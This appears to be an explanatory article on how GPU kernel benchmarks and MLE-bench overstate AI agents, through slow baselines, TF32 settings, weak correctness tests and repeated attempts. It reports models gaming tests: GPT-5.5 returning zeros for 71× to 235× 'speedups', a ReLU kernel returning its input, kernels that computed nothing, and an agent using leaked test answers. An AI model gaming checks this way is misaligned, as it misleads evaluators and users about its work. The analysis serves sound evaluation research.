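# Why GPU kernel benchmarks and machine-learning leaderboards overstate what AI engineering agents can do

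## How kernel benchmarks and machine-learning leaderboards produce a score

An AI engineering agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Researchers measure these agents partly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In kernel benchmarks, the agent tries to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic inside neural networks. The benchmark reports the speedup, which is the running time of an existing program (the baseline) divided by the running time of the new one, so 2× means half the time. Machine-learning leaderboards reuse old data-science competitions. The agent trains a predictive model, and the benchmark reports how often its predictions would have won a medal against the human entrants.

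*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced one machine-learning leaderboard and reported that its best agent won medals in 16.9% of competitions. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported 76.0%. In kernel writing, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average speedup of 1.43× for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under the usual protocol. With a faster baseline and more varied test inputs, the same kernels averaged 0.88×, which is slower than the baseline. Explaining this difference requires knowing what a kernel is and what the harness does with it. The harness is the software that runs a submission, checks its output and times it.

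### GPU kernels and what limits their speed

A graphics processor, or GPU, has many processing units that work on different parts of a job at the same time. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 of them, and each runs many threads, or separate sequences of instructions, at once. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation in parallel across those threads. To add two long lists of numbers, thread 1 adds the first pair, thread 2 adds the second pair, and so on. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for writing kernels. Most people who build neural networks instead write in PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that specialists have already tuned.

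A neural network runs the same kernels at every training step and for every answer to a user, so small speedups add up. *KernelBench*, the post in which Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab announced its benchmark, gives the example of ChatGPT, where even a 5% speedup would save significant energy and money. Good kernels also take a long time to appear. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but the first version of FlashAttention, the kernel that made its central operation efficient, did not appear until 2022. Specialists then needed two more years to adapt it to NVIDIA's next generation of hardware. An agent that could do this work in an afternoon would be very valuable.

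What makes a kernel slow is usually one of two things. The GPU has to fetch data from its main memory and write results back, and it has to do arithmetic. Since the two can overlap, NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* models the running time as the longer of them:

time ≈ max( bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic rate )

A computation is memory-bound if moving its data takes longer than doing its arithmetic, and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer. The V100, an older GPU, can do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 900 billion bytes a second to and from its main memory, so a computation has to perform about 139 operations per byte moved before arithmetic becomes the limit. ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, performs only one operation for every four bytes, so it is memory-bound. A large linear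 layer (in essence a matrix multiplication) performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 inputs together, which makes it compute-bound, but only about one per byte when it processes a single input, which makes it memory-bound. Speeding up the arithmetic may therefore help a service that handles requests in large batches but not one that handles them one at a time.

The standard way to speed up memory-bound work is operator fusion. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each row and applies ReLU. With three separate kernels, the GPU writes the whole intermediate result to memory twice and reads it back twice. One fused kernel does all three steps and keeps the intermediate results in fast on-chip storage. Fusion does little for compute-bound work, where gains come from using the hardware's matrix units better or from an algorithm that needs less arithmetic.

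The same formula gives a kernel's minimum possible running time. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the notes to a revised version of the benchmark, calculates this minimum for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, which need at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Moving the three matrices takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds therefore means that the benchmark timed something other than this multiplication.

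### KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 problems, each a short PyTorch program with code that generates its inputs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a loss function. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations that could be fused. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, including AlexNet and a small language model. For Level 2, a script picked one main operation and two to five follow-up operations at random, and a language model turned the list into PyTorch, so these problems are not working code from real projects.

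The model under test receives the PyTorch program and returns a replacement. It may write its own kernels for some of the operations, merge several operations into one, or leave parts of the original unchanged. The harness then runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. Each set has new values but the same tensor shapes (a tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its size along each dimension). Because computers round fractions, a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different answer, so the harness accepts differences up to a set tolerance. The original tolerance was 0.01, both absolute and relative to the reference value. The Stanford group called this generous and meant it to allow lower precision and alternative algorithms.

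Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five test inputs were enough by also running 100 generated kernels on a larger set of 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed on every input in both sets, and the 19 that produced wrong values failed on every input in both sets. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. This is decent evidence against accidental errors going undetected, but weaker evidence against missing errors that appear only for a different kind of input, since the same random generator produced both sets.

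If a kernel passes, the harness runs it three times to warm up, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. It times the PyTorch program the same way. The standard deviation across runs stayed below 3% of the mean. PyTorch has two common modes. Eager mode executes operations one at a time, while torch.compile first analyses the whole program and fuses operations where its rules allow. Ouyang and colleagues reported some results against both modes but based most of their analysis on eager mode.

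The final step turns 250 pairs of verdicts and times into a metric called fast_p:

fast_p = (number of problems with a correct kernel and a speedup greater than p) ÷ (number of problems)

fast_1 is the share of problems on which the model wrote a correct kernel that was faster than the baseline, fast_2 is the share on which the kernel was correct and more than twice as fast, and fast_0 is the share on which it was correct, regardless of speed. In the first round of tests, in February 2025, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3, with a single attempt and eager mode as the baseline. When the model could revise its kernel over ten rounds, using error messages and timing profiles, the figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. The choice of baseline also affected the scores, sometimes in an unexpected direction. On Level 1, the single-attempt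 figure was 12% against eager mode but 38% against torch.compile, which has overheads that weigh heavily on very small jobs.

Dozens of the Level 1 and Level 2 problems were so small that they finished within microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time spent on computation. The revised version enlarged these problems, aiming for running times between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU problem, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Speedups from before and after the revision are not really comparable.

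Ouyang and colleagues wrote that success on KernelBench "directly maps to production value". *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which presents a newer kernel benchmark, is more reserved. It calls KernelBench widely adopted but notes that KernelBench's Level 3 networks, such as ResNet and BERT, are no longer state of the art, and that a kernel can beat the PyTorch baseline without using the latest hardware features.

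### MLE-bench

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions. The organisers publish training data with the correct answers and withhold the answers to a test set. Teams submit predictions, and the site ranks them by a metric the organisers chose in advance. Chan and colleagues, at OpenAI, started from 5,673 finished competitions, set aside those organised by Kaggle's users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 22 of these as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They estimated that another 38 would take two to ten hours and the other 15 would take longer.

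Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. The agent gets the competition's description, the remaining training data and the test questions. In the standard setup, it has 24 hours and one mid-range GPU to produce a file of predictions. It can check the file's format but never sees its test score.

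The benchmark grades only the agent's final submission on the hidden test set, so the agent has to grade its earlier attempts itself. It usually holds back part of the training data, trains on the rest and measures its predictions on the part held back, which gives a validation score. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in AIDE, the program that steered the best agent in the original study and that many later agents extend. AIDE drafts several candidate solutions, repairs those that crash, and makes one change at a time to the best of those that run. It then submits the candidate with the highest validation score, and the benchmark grades that submission on the hidden test set. The difference between the validation score that guided the search and the test score is the generalization gap.

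The benchmark awards medals based on where a test score would have placed on Kaggle's final leaderboard. The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's rules and depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entrants |
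| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entrants |

In the Statoil competition, 3,330 teams tried to tell icebergs from ships in radar images. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), gold went to the first 16 places and required a log loss of 0.11374 or better. Log loss penalises confident wrong answers, and lower is better. Answering "50% iceberg" every time gives 0.693, so an agent has to do much better than that to win gold. In a May 2022 competition on synthetic tabular data, gold required 0.99823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository lists that competition among its known problems because the top and median scores are almost the same. A medal there can depend on a difference that no user of the model would notice.

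Agents are ranked by their scores on the new split, while the human teams were ranked on the original test data. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions score about the same on both, so the comparison is reasonable on average, though not exact for each competition. They also note that agents may use methods that did not exist when the humans competed. The humans, however, often had weeks or months to work.

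The headline figure is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, including bronze. OpenAI recommends at least three runs because agents' results vary considerably between runs. In an April 2026 copy of its public leaderboard, the top entry, from February, scored 77.78%. Its developers had acknowledged that their agent used test answers leaked through faulty data files in some competitions. The best entries not marked for this scored 61.33%. *Pro² Agent* reports 76.0% from a single run with 48 hours per competition, twice the standard time. Winning a medal in one more competition raises a single run's score by 1.3 percentage points.

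### Many results, one number

Suppose an agent writes ten correct kernels. Nine run at 0.9×, which is to say slower than the baseline, and one at 400×.

The arithmetic mean of the ten speedups is about 41×. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers together and takes the tenth root, is about 1.66×. Fast_1 is 10%, and the median is 0.9×. A headline of "41× faster on average" would be arithmetically correct but almost useless to a prospective user, since nine of the ten new kernels are slower than the programs they replace. If each baseline program takes one millisecond, the ten baselines take 10 milliseconds in total. The replacements take the same total time to within a few thousandths of a millisecond, because the one fast kernel saves about as much time as the other nine lose.

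If the fast kernel is found to be wrong and is excluded, both means fall to 0.9× and fast_1 falls to zero. Outliers of this size occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues report a 374× "speedup" from a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct as long as every test input is positive.

The geometric mean is the usual compromise. *Kernel Foundry* (2026), which describes a system that evolves kernels over many generations, reports it alongside the arithmetic mean and fast_1, citing its resistance to outliers. That resistance is only partial, as the 1.66× figure shows. The paper's geometric mean also includes only correct kernels, so a model that fails on the hard problems can score higher than one that solves them slowly. Fast_p counts the failures, but it treats speedups of 1.01× and 400× alike.

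A score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Average-of-k is the mean result of k independent attempts at a task, and best-of-k is the best result among them. If an agent wins a medal in two of eight attempts at a competition, its average is 25%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts, drawn at random from the eight, wins a medal is 79%. Chan and colleagues found that their best agent's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. On KernelBench's Level 2, DeepSeek-V3's fast_1 rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with the best of a hundred. The difference is smaller when an agent is consistent. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes an agent for long research tasks, reports a mean of 70.2% over three runs on MLE-bench, and 72.0% when a competition counts as won if any of the runs won it.

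Best-of-k is a fair measure for kernels if the user can also generate k candidates and test them properly. It is less fair for competitions, where somebody has to pick the best candidate without seeing the test score.

Thresholds can also hide real differences between agents. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of their apparent saturation came from reducing each run to pass or fail. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the ten best agents tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human, although their contest scores differ clearly. A coarse score may therefore understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it.

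### Brittle gains

A brittle gain is a measured improvement that disappears when conditions change as they would in ordinary use. Typical changes are a different batch size, negative numbers among the inputs, a newer GPU, or next month's data instead of last month's. Any program breaks under some conditions, so failures outside ordinary use don't count. A kernel for 16-bit numbers, for example, is not brittle just because it fails on text.

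In a false result, the measured gain never existed, even under the benchmark's own conditions. The Scaling Intelligence Lab describes "kernels" that compute nothing. The harness happened to read the output from a region of memory where the reference program had just left the right answer, so it recorded a correct and extremely fast run. A closer look at the original measurement exposes the error without any change of conditions. The ReLU kernel that returned its input is close to the border between a false result and a real one that disappears when conditions change. It is correct and fast on positive numbers, but a ReLU exists to deal with negative ones, so the gain disappears in any real network.

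Some gains are real but narrow. A kernel written for exactly one tensor shape can beat a general one by a wide margin, because it can fix loop lengths and memory layout in advance. KernelBench deliberately tests only the specified shapes, since its makers wanted cheap, specialised kernels. Such a kernel is worth having if a company serves one model at one batch size all year, because its failure on other shapes doesn't matter there. The same kernel would be brittle in a general-purpose library. Whether a gain is brittle therefore depends on how the kernel is used, and an evaluator cannot judge this without some idea of where the program will run.

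Noise is variation in results when nothing of interest has changed. If single timings scatter by 3% and are independent, the mean of 100 has an uncertainty of about 0.3%, so a measured speedup of 1.05× is unlikely to be due to chance. But repeating a measurement does not remove bias. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a case in which a home-made timing loop paused between runs, the GPU lowered its clock speed during the pauses, and the researchers wrongly retracted a real speedup. Noise is larger for agents on MLE-bench because the whole search can go differently each time, so a two-point lead based on one run per agent is weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

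### From a score to a claim of usefulness

Somebody who reads "1.4× faster" or "medals in three quarters of competitions" and concludes that the agent can do useful engineering has taken several steps at once. Written out, the argument needs these premises:

1. The baseline is what a practitioner would use. One KernelBench problem multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and the PyTorch program builds the diagonal matrix in full, zeros included. A model's kernel scaled the rows directly and ran 13× faster, but an engineer who cared about speed could have written the scaling in PyTorch. For MLE-bench the baseline is a human leaderboard, some of it more than ten years old.
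2. The output is correct, on all the inputs that matter and to the precision that the user needs.
3. The harness measured the intended work. The program did the computation while the clock was running, or the agent learned from the training data and did not find the answers in a stray file.
4. The gain holds beyond the measured conditions, that is, for the shapes, number formats, hardware and data that the user will actually have.
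5. Selection has not inflated the score. Whoever tries many candidates and reports the best one picks up some luck along with the quality, unless a fresh measurement follows.
6. The score reflects ability that carries over to new problems. A model may have read the winning solutions to old Kaggle competitions during training. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o and found none, but made no promise about later models.
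7. The gain matters in a whole system. If a kernel accounts for 4% of a program's running time, doubling its speed saves 2%.

*MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes agents that worked on a large live search engine under engineers' supervision. In one campaign they completed 1,097 experiments, and the best resulting model raised search volume by 0.23% in a test on real users. Raj also reports that offline metrics, the kind a benchmark can compute, did not always predict the effect on users, so the team had to recalibrate the agents' objective.

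How much each premise matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants one fast kernel for one fixed job can ignore premise 6, because it doesn't matter whether the model invented the method or remembered it. For a company that wants to know whether its models could speed up AI research, premise 6 is almost all that matters. Chan and colleagues also proposed MLE-bench for this second purpose, as a possible measure of model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. They added that its tasks come with clear problem statements, clean data and a metric to optimise, while in real research working out the data and the metric is often part of the problem.

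## Speedups measured against a slow baseline

A speedup is a ratio, so it rises when the new program is fast, and it also rises when the old one is slower than it needs to be. Suppose an agent's kernel runs 3× faster than the baseline, but an ordinary setting would have made the baseline twice as fast. The reported figure then splits into two factors:

reported speedup = (slow baseline ÷ good baseline) × (good baseline ÷ new kernel) = 2 × 1.5 = 3

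Anyone can get the factor of 2 by changing the setting, so only the factor of 1.5 comes from the agent's kernel. On KernelBench, the avoidable factor can come from the number format, the mode in which PyTorch runs, or the time it takes to start a kernel.

### What slows a baseline down

NVIDIA's GPUs have CUDA cores for ordinary arithmetic and Tensor Cores, which are much faster, for matrix multiplication. KernelBench's problems use 32-bit numbers (FP32), and by default PyTorch multiplies FP32 matrices on the CUDA cores. Since the A100 of 2020, Tensor Cores have been able to take the same 32-bit inputs and drop some of their digits, using a format called TF32 that one line of PyTorch turns on. Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of up to 8× for compute-bound multiplications, with negligible loss of accuracy when running a neural network. An agent can therefore produce code that runs several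 times faster than the default baseline by switching on TF32 and calling cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library of tuned matrix routines that PyTorch itself calls. The user gets no better kernel than the one they already had. For work that needs all the digits, such as some scientific computing, FP32 is still the right baseline, but then a TF32 kernel is not an equivalent replacement.

PyTorch's eager mode also loses speed because it does not fuse operations. In KernelBench's problem 88, eager mode launches seven kernels to compute GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, from its formula. GPT-5.5 fused all seven steps into one kernel that ran 8.5× faster and used about half the memory. This gain over eager mode is real, and it does not come from TF32, because GELU contains no matrix multiplication. But torch.compile is designed to do this sort of fusion automatically, so someone who already compiles their models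 should expect a smaller gain. Compiled code is not always faster than eager mode, as the first KernelBench results on very small jobs showed, so a careful evaluator would time both and use the faster one as the baseline for each problem.

Launching a kernel also takes a few microseconds, however little work the kernel does. Suppose a launch takes 5 microseconds, and a program runs four operations as separate kernels, each needing 1 microsecond of computation. If nothing overlaps, the program takes 24 microseconds. A single fused kernel takes 9 microseconds, a speedup of 2.7×, even if it does the same amount of computation. With a thousand times as much computation, the two times are 4,020 and 4,005 microseconds, and fusion saves only about 0.4%.

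CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, remove much of this overhead by recording a sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single call. Eager mode and torch.compile's default setting don't use them, though another torch.compile setting does. On small jobs, an agent can therefore beat either baseline by replaying the same kernels from a graph. Launch overhead does slow services that generate text one token at a time, but widely used serving programs such as vLLM already use CUDA Graphs.

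The enlarged problems in the Scaling Intelligence Lab's KernelBench v0.1 run for milliseconds, so the overhead of a few kernel launches hardly affects their timings. But the revision did not change the number format, and Zhang and colleagues consider the missing TF32 setting the main source of inflated speedups.

### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, tested seven models in May 2026 and published the results in July. Each model had five independent attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct kernel counted. In each attempt, the model received the PyTorch program once and returned a kernel without compiling or timing anything. All timings come from NVIDIA's H200.

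The protocol changes the baseline to eager PyTorch with TF32 switched on and requires a kernel to be correct on four versions of the test inputs: the originals, and the originals multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs catch the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged. Tensor shapes stay fixed, as in KernelBench, and the harness times kernels only on the original inputs. Zhang and colleagues also dropped three Level 2 problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, which scored speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×.

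| Model | Average speedup | Correct | Faster than baseline | Uses less memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
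| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

No model's geometric mean speedup across its correct kernels reached 1× on any of the three levels. GPT-5.5 came closest, with 0.90× on single operations, 0.85× on fused chains and 0.92× on complete networks.

How much each change contributed to GPT-5.5's fall from 1.43× to 0.88× depends on the level. On Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the time, the TF32 baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the additional inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85×. On Level 1, the additional inputs lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90×. This makes sense because many Level 1 problems contain no multiplication for TF32 to accelerate, and they are also the easiest to cheat on.

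Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems that each change affects. The TF32 baseline affects a problem if it at least halves the speedup of one or more of the seven models. The additional inputs affect a problem if at least one model's kernel passes the usual test but fails on those inputs. Of the 250 problems, 21.2% are affected only by the baseline, 11.6% only by the inputs, 2.4% by both, and 64.8% by neither. The baseline alone affects 16 problems on Level 1, 32 on Level 2, and 5 on Level 3, while the inputs alone affect 26, 2, and 1. Since one model is enough for a problem to count, the share of affected problems is probably smaller for any single model.

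A fused kernel needs no memory for intermediate results, and GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 problems, 64% of Level 2 problems and 36% of Level 3 problems. Overall, 28% of its correct kernels raised peak memory use. KernelBench's standard score does not include memory use, but a faster kernel is no help if the model no longer fits on the GPU. Using less memory did not reliably make kernels faster, because many of the problems are compute-bound.

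Kernels that average below 1× can still be useful. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of the problems, so a user who timed both programs and kept the faster one would save time overall, provided the kernels were correct. The average also depends on what counts as correct. When Zhang and colleagues made the numerical tolerance ten times stricter, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The kernels were the same, but many slow ones that add up long lists of numbers now failed the test and dropped out of the average.

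### Problem 94

Problem 94 on Level 2 multiplies two matrices, adds a constant, applies two simple functions and normalises the result. GPT-5.5 used cuBLAS for the multiplication and fused the remaining four steps into one kernel. Zhang and colleagues report a speedup of 0.21× with 32-bit numbers and 1.70× with BF16, a 16-bit format standard in today's language models. They present this as a case where the same optimisation fails or succeeds depending on how fast the multiplication is.

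By their estimate, the TF32 baseline spends about 0.80 milliseconds on the multiplication and 0.15 on the other steps, for a total of 0.95. If fusion reduced the time for the other steps to zero, the speedup would be 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.19×. In BF16, the multiplication takes about 0.40 milliseconds and the total is 0.55, so the upper limit is 0.55 ÷ 0.40, or 1.38×. In general, a faster multiplication leaves room for a larger speedup from fusing the other steps.

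The measured speedups do not fit these timings. Saving at most 0.15 milliseconds out of 0.95 cannot explain a fivefold slowdown. At 0.21×, GPT-5.5's program took about 4.5 milliseconds. If the fused kernel caused the slowdown, it must have taken about 3.7 milliseconds, some 25 times as long as the four kernels it replaced. Zhang and colleagues mention that the fused kernel keeps fewer of the GPU's units busy, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a slowdown. The BF16 result is too fast for the timings, since a speedup of 1.70× implies 0.32 milliseconds, less than the multiplication alone is supposed to take. The estimate of the savings also looks wrong, because they say that fusion avoids moving 2 megabytes, which takes the H200 less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

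The multiplication is the most likely cause. Zhang and colleagues say their correction replaces the baseline's timing without changing the existing harness. If that harness timed the agents' programs with TF32 still switched off, every program that left its multiplication to PyTorch or cuBLAS ran it on the slow units, while the baseline ran it on the fast ones. One would then expect a slowdown of four or five times.

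Another case from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote a small Level 3 network to store its weights transposed and left the multiplications to PyTorch. The rewritten version scored 0.26×, although they report that the multiplications ran as fast as before. They acknowledge as a limitation that the correction penalises models for handing work to cuBLAS, but regard this as intended.

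This is an inference from the published numbers, and timing both programs with TF32 switched on would settle it. If it is right, part of the fall from 1.43× to 0.88× reflects whether a model set the TF32 flag, and a user who sets the flag for the whole program would get an average speedup above 0.88×. The original 1.43× would still be inflated, because the additional inputs alone lower it and some kernels were faster only because of TF32.

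### BF16 and repeated attempts

PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so a BF16 comparison doesn't depend on the flag. Zhang and colleagues ran all seven models again with the same four sets of inputs, this time asking for BF16 kernels. GPT-5.5's speedup was 0.90× on Level 1, 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3. Five of the seven models beat the baseline on Level 2, and three did on Level 3. On 21 Level 2 problems, the speedup rose from below 1× in the 32-bit test to above 1× in the BF16 test.

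This is good evidence that the models can write useful fused kernels. However, the average speedup leaves out failures, and GPT-5.5 was correct on only 84.5% of the Level 2 problems in BF16, against 99% before. If a user kept the PyTorch program wherever the kernel failed, the average would be about 1.5×, which is still a substantial gain. The baseline was again eager mode, though, and torch.compile helps most with chains of operations. BF16 is also closer than FP32 to what companies run, so the BF16 figures are probably more relevant to most users.

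The other big restriction is that the model gets only one turn. Few engineers would submit a kernel without compiling or timing it. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Chinese company ByteDance to work on kernels with a compiler, a correctness test and a profiler. It can take up to 200 turns per problem and is scored on the fastest correct kernel it finds. Over all 250 KernelBench problems, its average speedup was 2.60× over eager mode and 2.11× over torch.compile, and it beat the compiled program on 96.8% of them. The average speedup over torch.compile was 1.87× on Level 1, 2.80× on Level 2 and 1.52× on Level 3.

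Some of this came from the training, but general models also did well when they could iterate. In the same loop, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 1.46× speedup over torch.compile, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.42×. A version of ByteDance's model trained to answer in one turn reached only 0.89× the speed of eager mode. These results are not directly comparable with those in KernelBench-Verified because the GPUs and models differ, but they suggest that single-turn tests substantially understate what an agent can do.

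When Dai and colleagues trained the model with a reward proportional to its speedup, easy problems and outliers dominated, and the final average speedup over torch.compile was 1.25×. They got much better results by rewarding fixed milestones, with the top reward for a kernel at least 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile.

Using a compiled baseline resolves the objection about eager mode but not the one about number formats. Torch.compile leaves TF32 off unless the user turns it on, so some of the average 2.11× speedup on 32-bit problems may still come from TF32. Dai and colleagues also checked correctness on five random inputs, as KernelBench does, and did not test rescaled or negative ones. Their result makes it very likely that agents with feedback beat a program compiled with default settings, but it is unknown how much of the speedup would remain against a compiled program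 that uses TF32.

Other groups also report gains over compilers. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* averaged a 1.56× speedup over the default setting of PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, on the 100 Level 1 problems. Outside neural networks, *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 5.0× over compilers that parallelise code automatically, on a benchmark that includes kernels from scientific computing. This maximum gives little indication of the typical speedup.

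### Distance from the hardware's limit

Any software baseline can be weak, or become weak when a new version of PyTorch comes out. The alternative is to compare a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating this limit, reports that eager PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the limit on KernelBench Level 1, 21.6 times on Level 2 and 54.6 times on Level 3. A kernel that is twice as fast as eager PyTorch on a typical Level 3 network therefore still takes about 27 times the limit. However, the limit assumes ideal fusion, and no real program for a complete network is likely to get near it.

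NVIDIA built *SOL-ExecBench* around this idea (SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the limit). It used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from the code of 124 AI models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. After sampling, expert review and trial runs by agents, 235 problems remained: 94 single operations (L1), 82 fused blocks (L2), 33 kernels for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (Quantization) and 26 building blocks from serving software (FlashInfer-Bench). Most problems have 16 different input sizes, and 46 come from the backward pass used in training. The benchmark targets NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU.

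SOLAR derives the limit for each input size. It runs the PyTorch program to record its operations and tensor shapes, rewrites the operations in a common notation, and counts the arithmetic and the bytes that a perfectly fused program would have to move. The limit is the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, as in the formula for memory-bound and compute-bound work. The score then places a kernel's time T between the limit L and a baseline time B:

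score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, a kernel at the limit scores 1, and an incorrect kernel scores 0. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50 ÷ 75, or 0.67.

The score still depends on the baseline. If the baseline took 200 microseconds, the same kernel would score 150 ÷ 175, or 0.86. NVIDIA tries to keep the baseline strong by having agents optimise each PyTorch program over several rounds, using only PyTorch and standard Python packages. It has not released the optimised programs and may replace them with faster ones. In NVIDIA's own test, they had a median score of 0.732 on a scale where the plain PyTorch program scores 0.5. NVIDIA then reset the scale so that the optimised programs score 0.5, which means later scores are not directly comparable with the 0.732.

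In the same test, a program's speedup over plain PyTorch was a poor guide to how much room for improvement remained. Across all the input sizes, the speedup and the remaining distance from the limit were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.10). Some programs were 10× faster than PyTorch but still took more than 10 times as long as the limit.

The limit can also be inaccurate. SOLAR uses the shapes of tensors but not their values, so it cannot account for savings that depend on those values. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix problem, it would presumably count the multiplications by zero, and a kernel that skips them could then legitimately beat the limit. NVIDIA treats any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation, which seems right, since a kernel that cheats could produce the same result. The limit may also be unreachable in practice because the GPU slows down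 when it gets hot or draws too much power, so a low score may mean either a poor kernel or an unrealistic limit.

Scores on SOL-ExecBench rose quickly during 2026. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a three-week run by the coding company Cursor and NVIDIA. Their agents beat the optimised baseline on 149 of the 235 problems, with an average speedup of 1.38× and a median score of 0.56. A month later, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* reported wins on 90% of the problems and an average speedup of 2.24× after one day of search.

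Results also depend on how the agents search. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one L1 problem, a single agent got stuck at 0.441, below the baseline, while several agents sharing their conclusions reached 0.546.

The newest results are in Amazon's *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. On 11 November 2026 its kernels led three of the benchmark's public rankings, with mean scores of 0.823 on L1, 0.819 on L2 and 0.910 on Quantization. Across the 209 problems in those rankings, the kernels averaged a 4.40× speedup over the optimised baseline, and only two were slower than it. The benchmark's site timed the kernels on its own GPUs. A weak baseline can hardly explain a gain of this size, because this baseline was already faster than what most PyTorch users run.

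Amazon's figures also show that the choice of baseline can more than double a reported speedup. On its own machines, the company found its kernels 11.2× faster than default torch.compile. The site's figure for the same kernels against NVIDIA's baseline was 4.47×, which Amazon uses as its headline. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to torch.compile being about 2.11 times slower than NVIDIA's baseline and to the higher clock speed of Amazon's GPUs, worth a factor of about 1.19. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2.

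A kernel can score high and still be much slower than a perfect one. On Quantization, a perfect kernel would be about 38× faster than the baseline, while Amazon's kernels average 9.19×. They score 0.910 but take roughly four times as long as a perfect kernel would. The score flattens out at high speedups, so Qu and colleagues had their agents maximise the speedup instead. On L1 and L2, a perfect kernel would be about 10× faster than the baseline. Amazon's kernels average 4.04× and 3.62×, so they take between two and three times as long as a perfect kernel would.

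Gains are much smaller where human specialists have already spent years on a kernel. Lin and colleagues report that their agents' matrix multiplication reached 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, although it was up to 9% faster on the small batches typical of text generation. Kundu and colleagues beat cuBLAS by 3.2% on one fixed size after eight hours of search with a detailed guide written by humans. Attention, the central operation of language models, left more room for improvement. For one variant, Lin and colleagues measured an 84% speedup over a human-optimised kernel from FlashInfer, a library that specialists write for serving language models.

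## Wrong kernels that pass the correctness test

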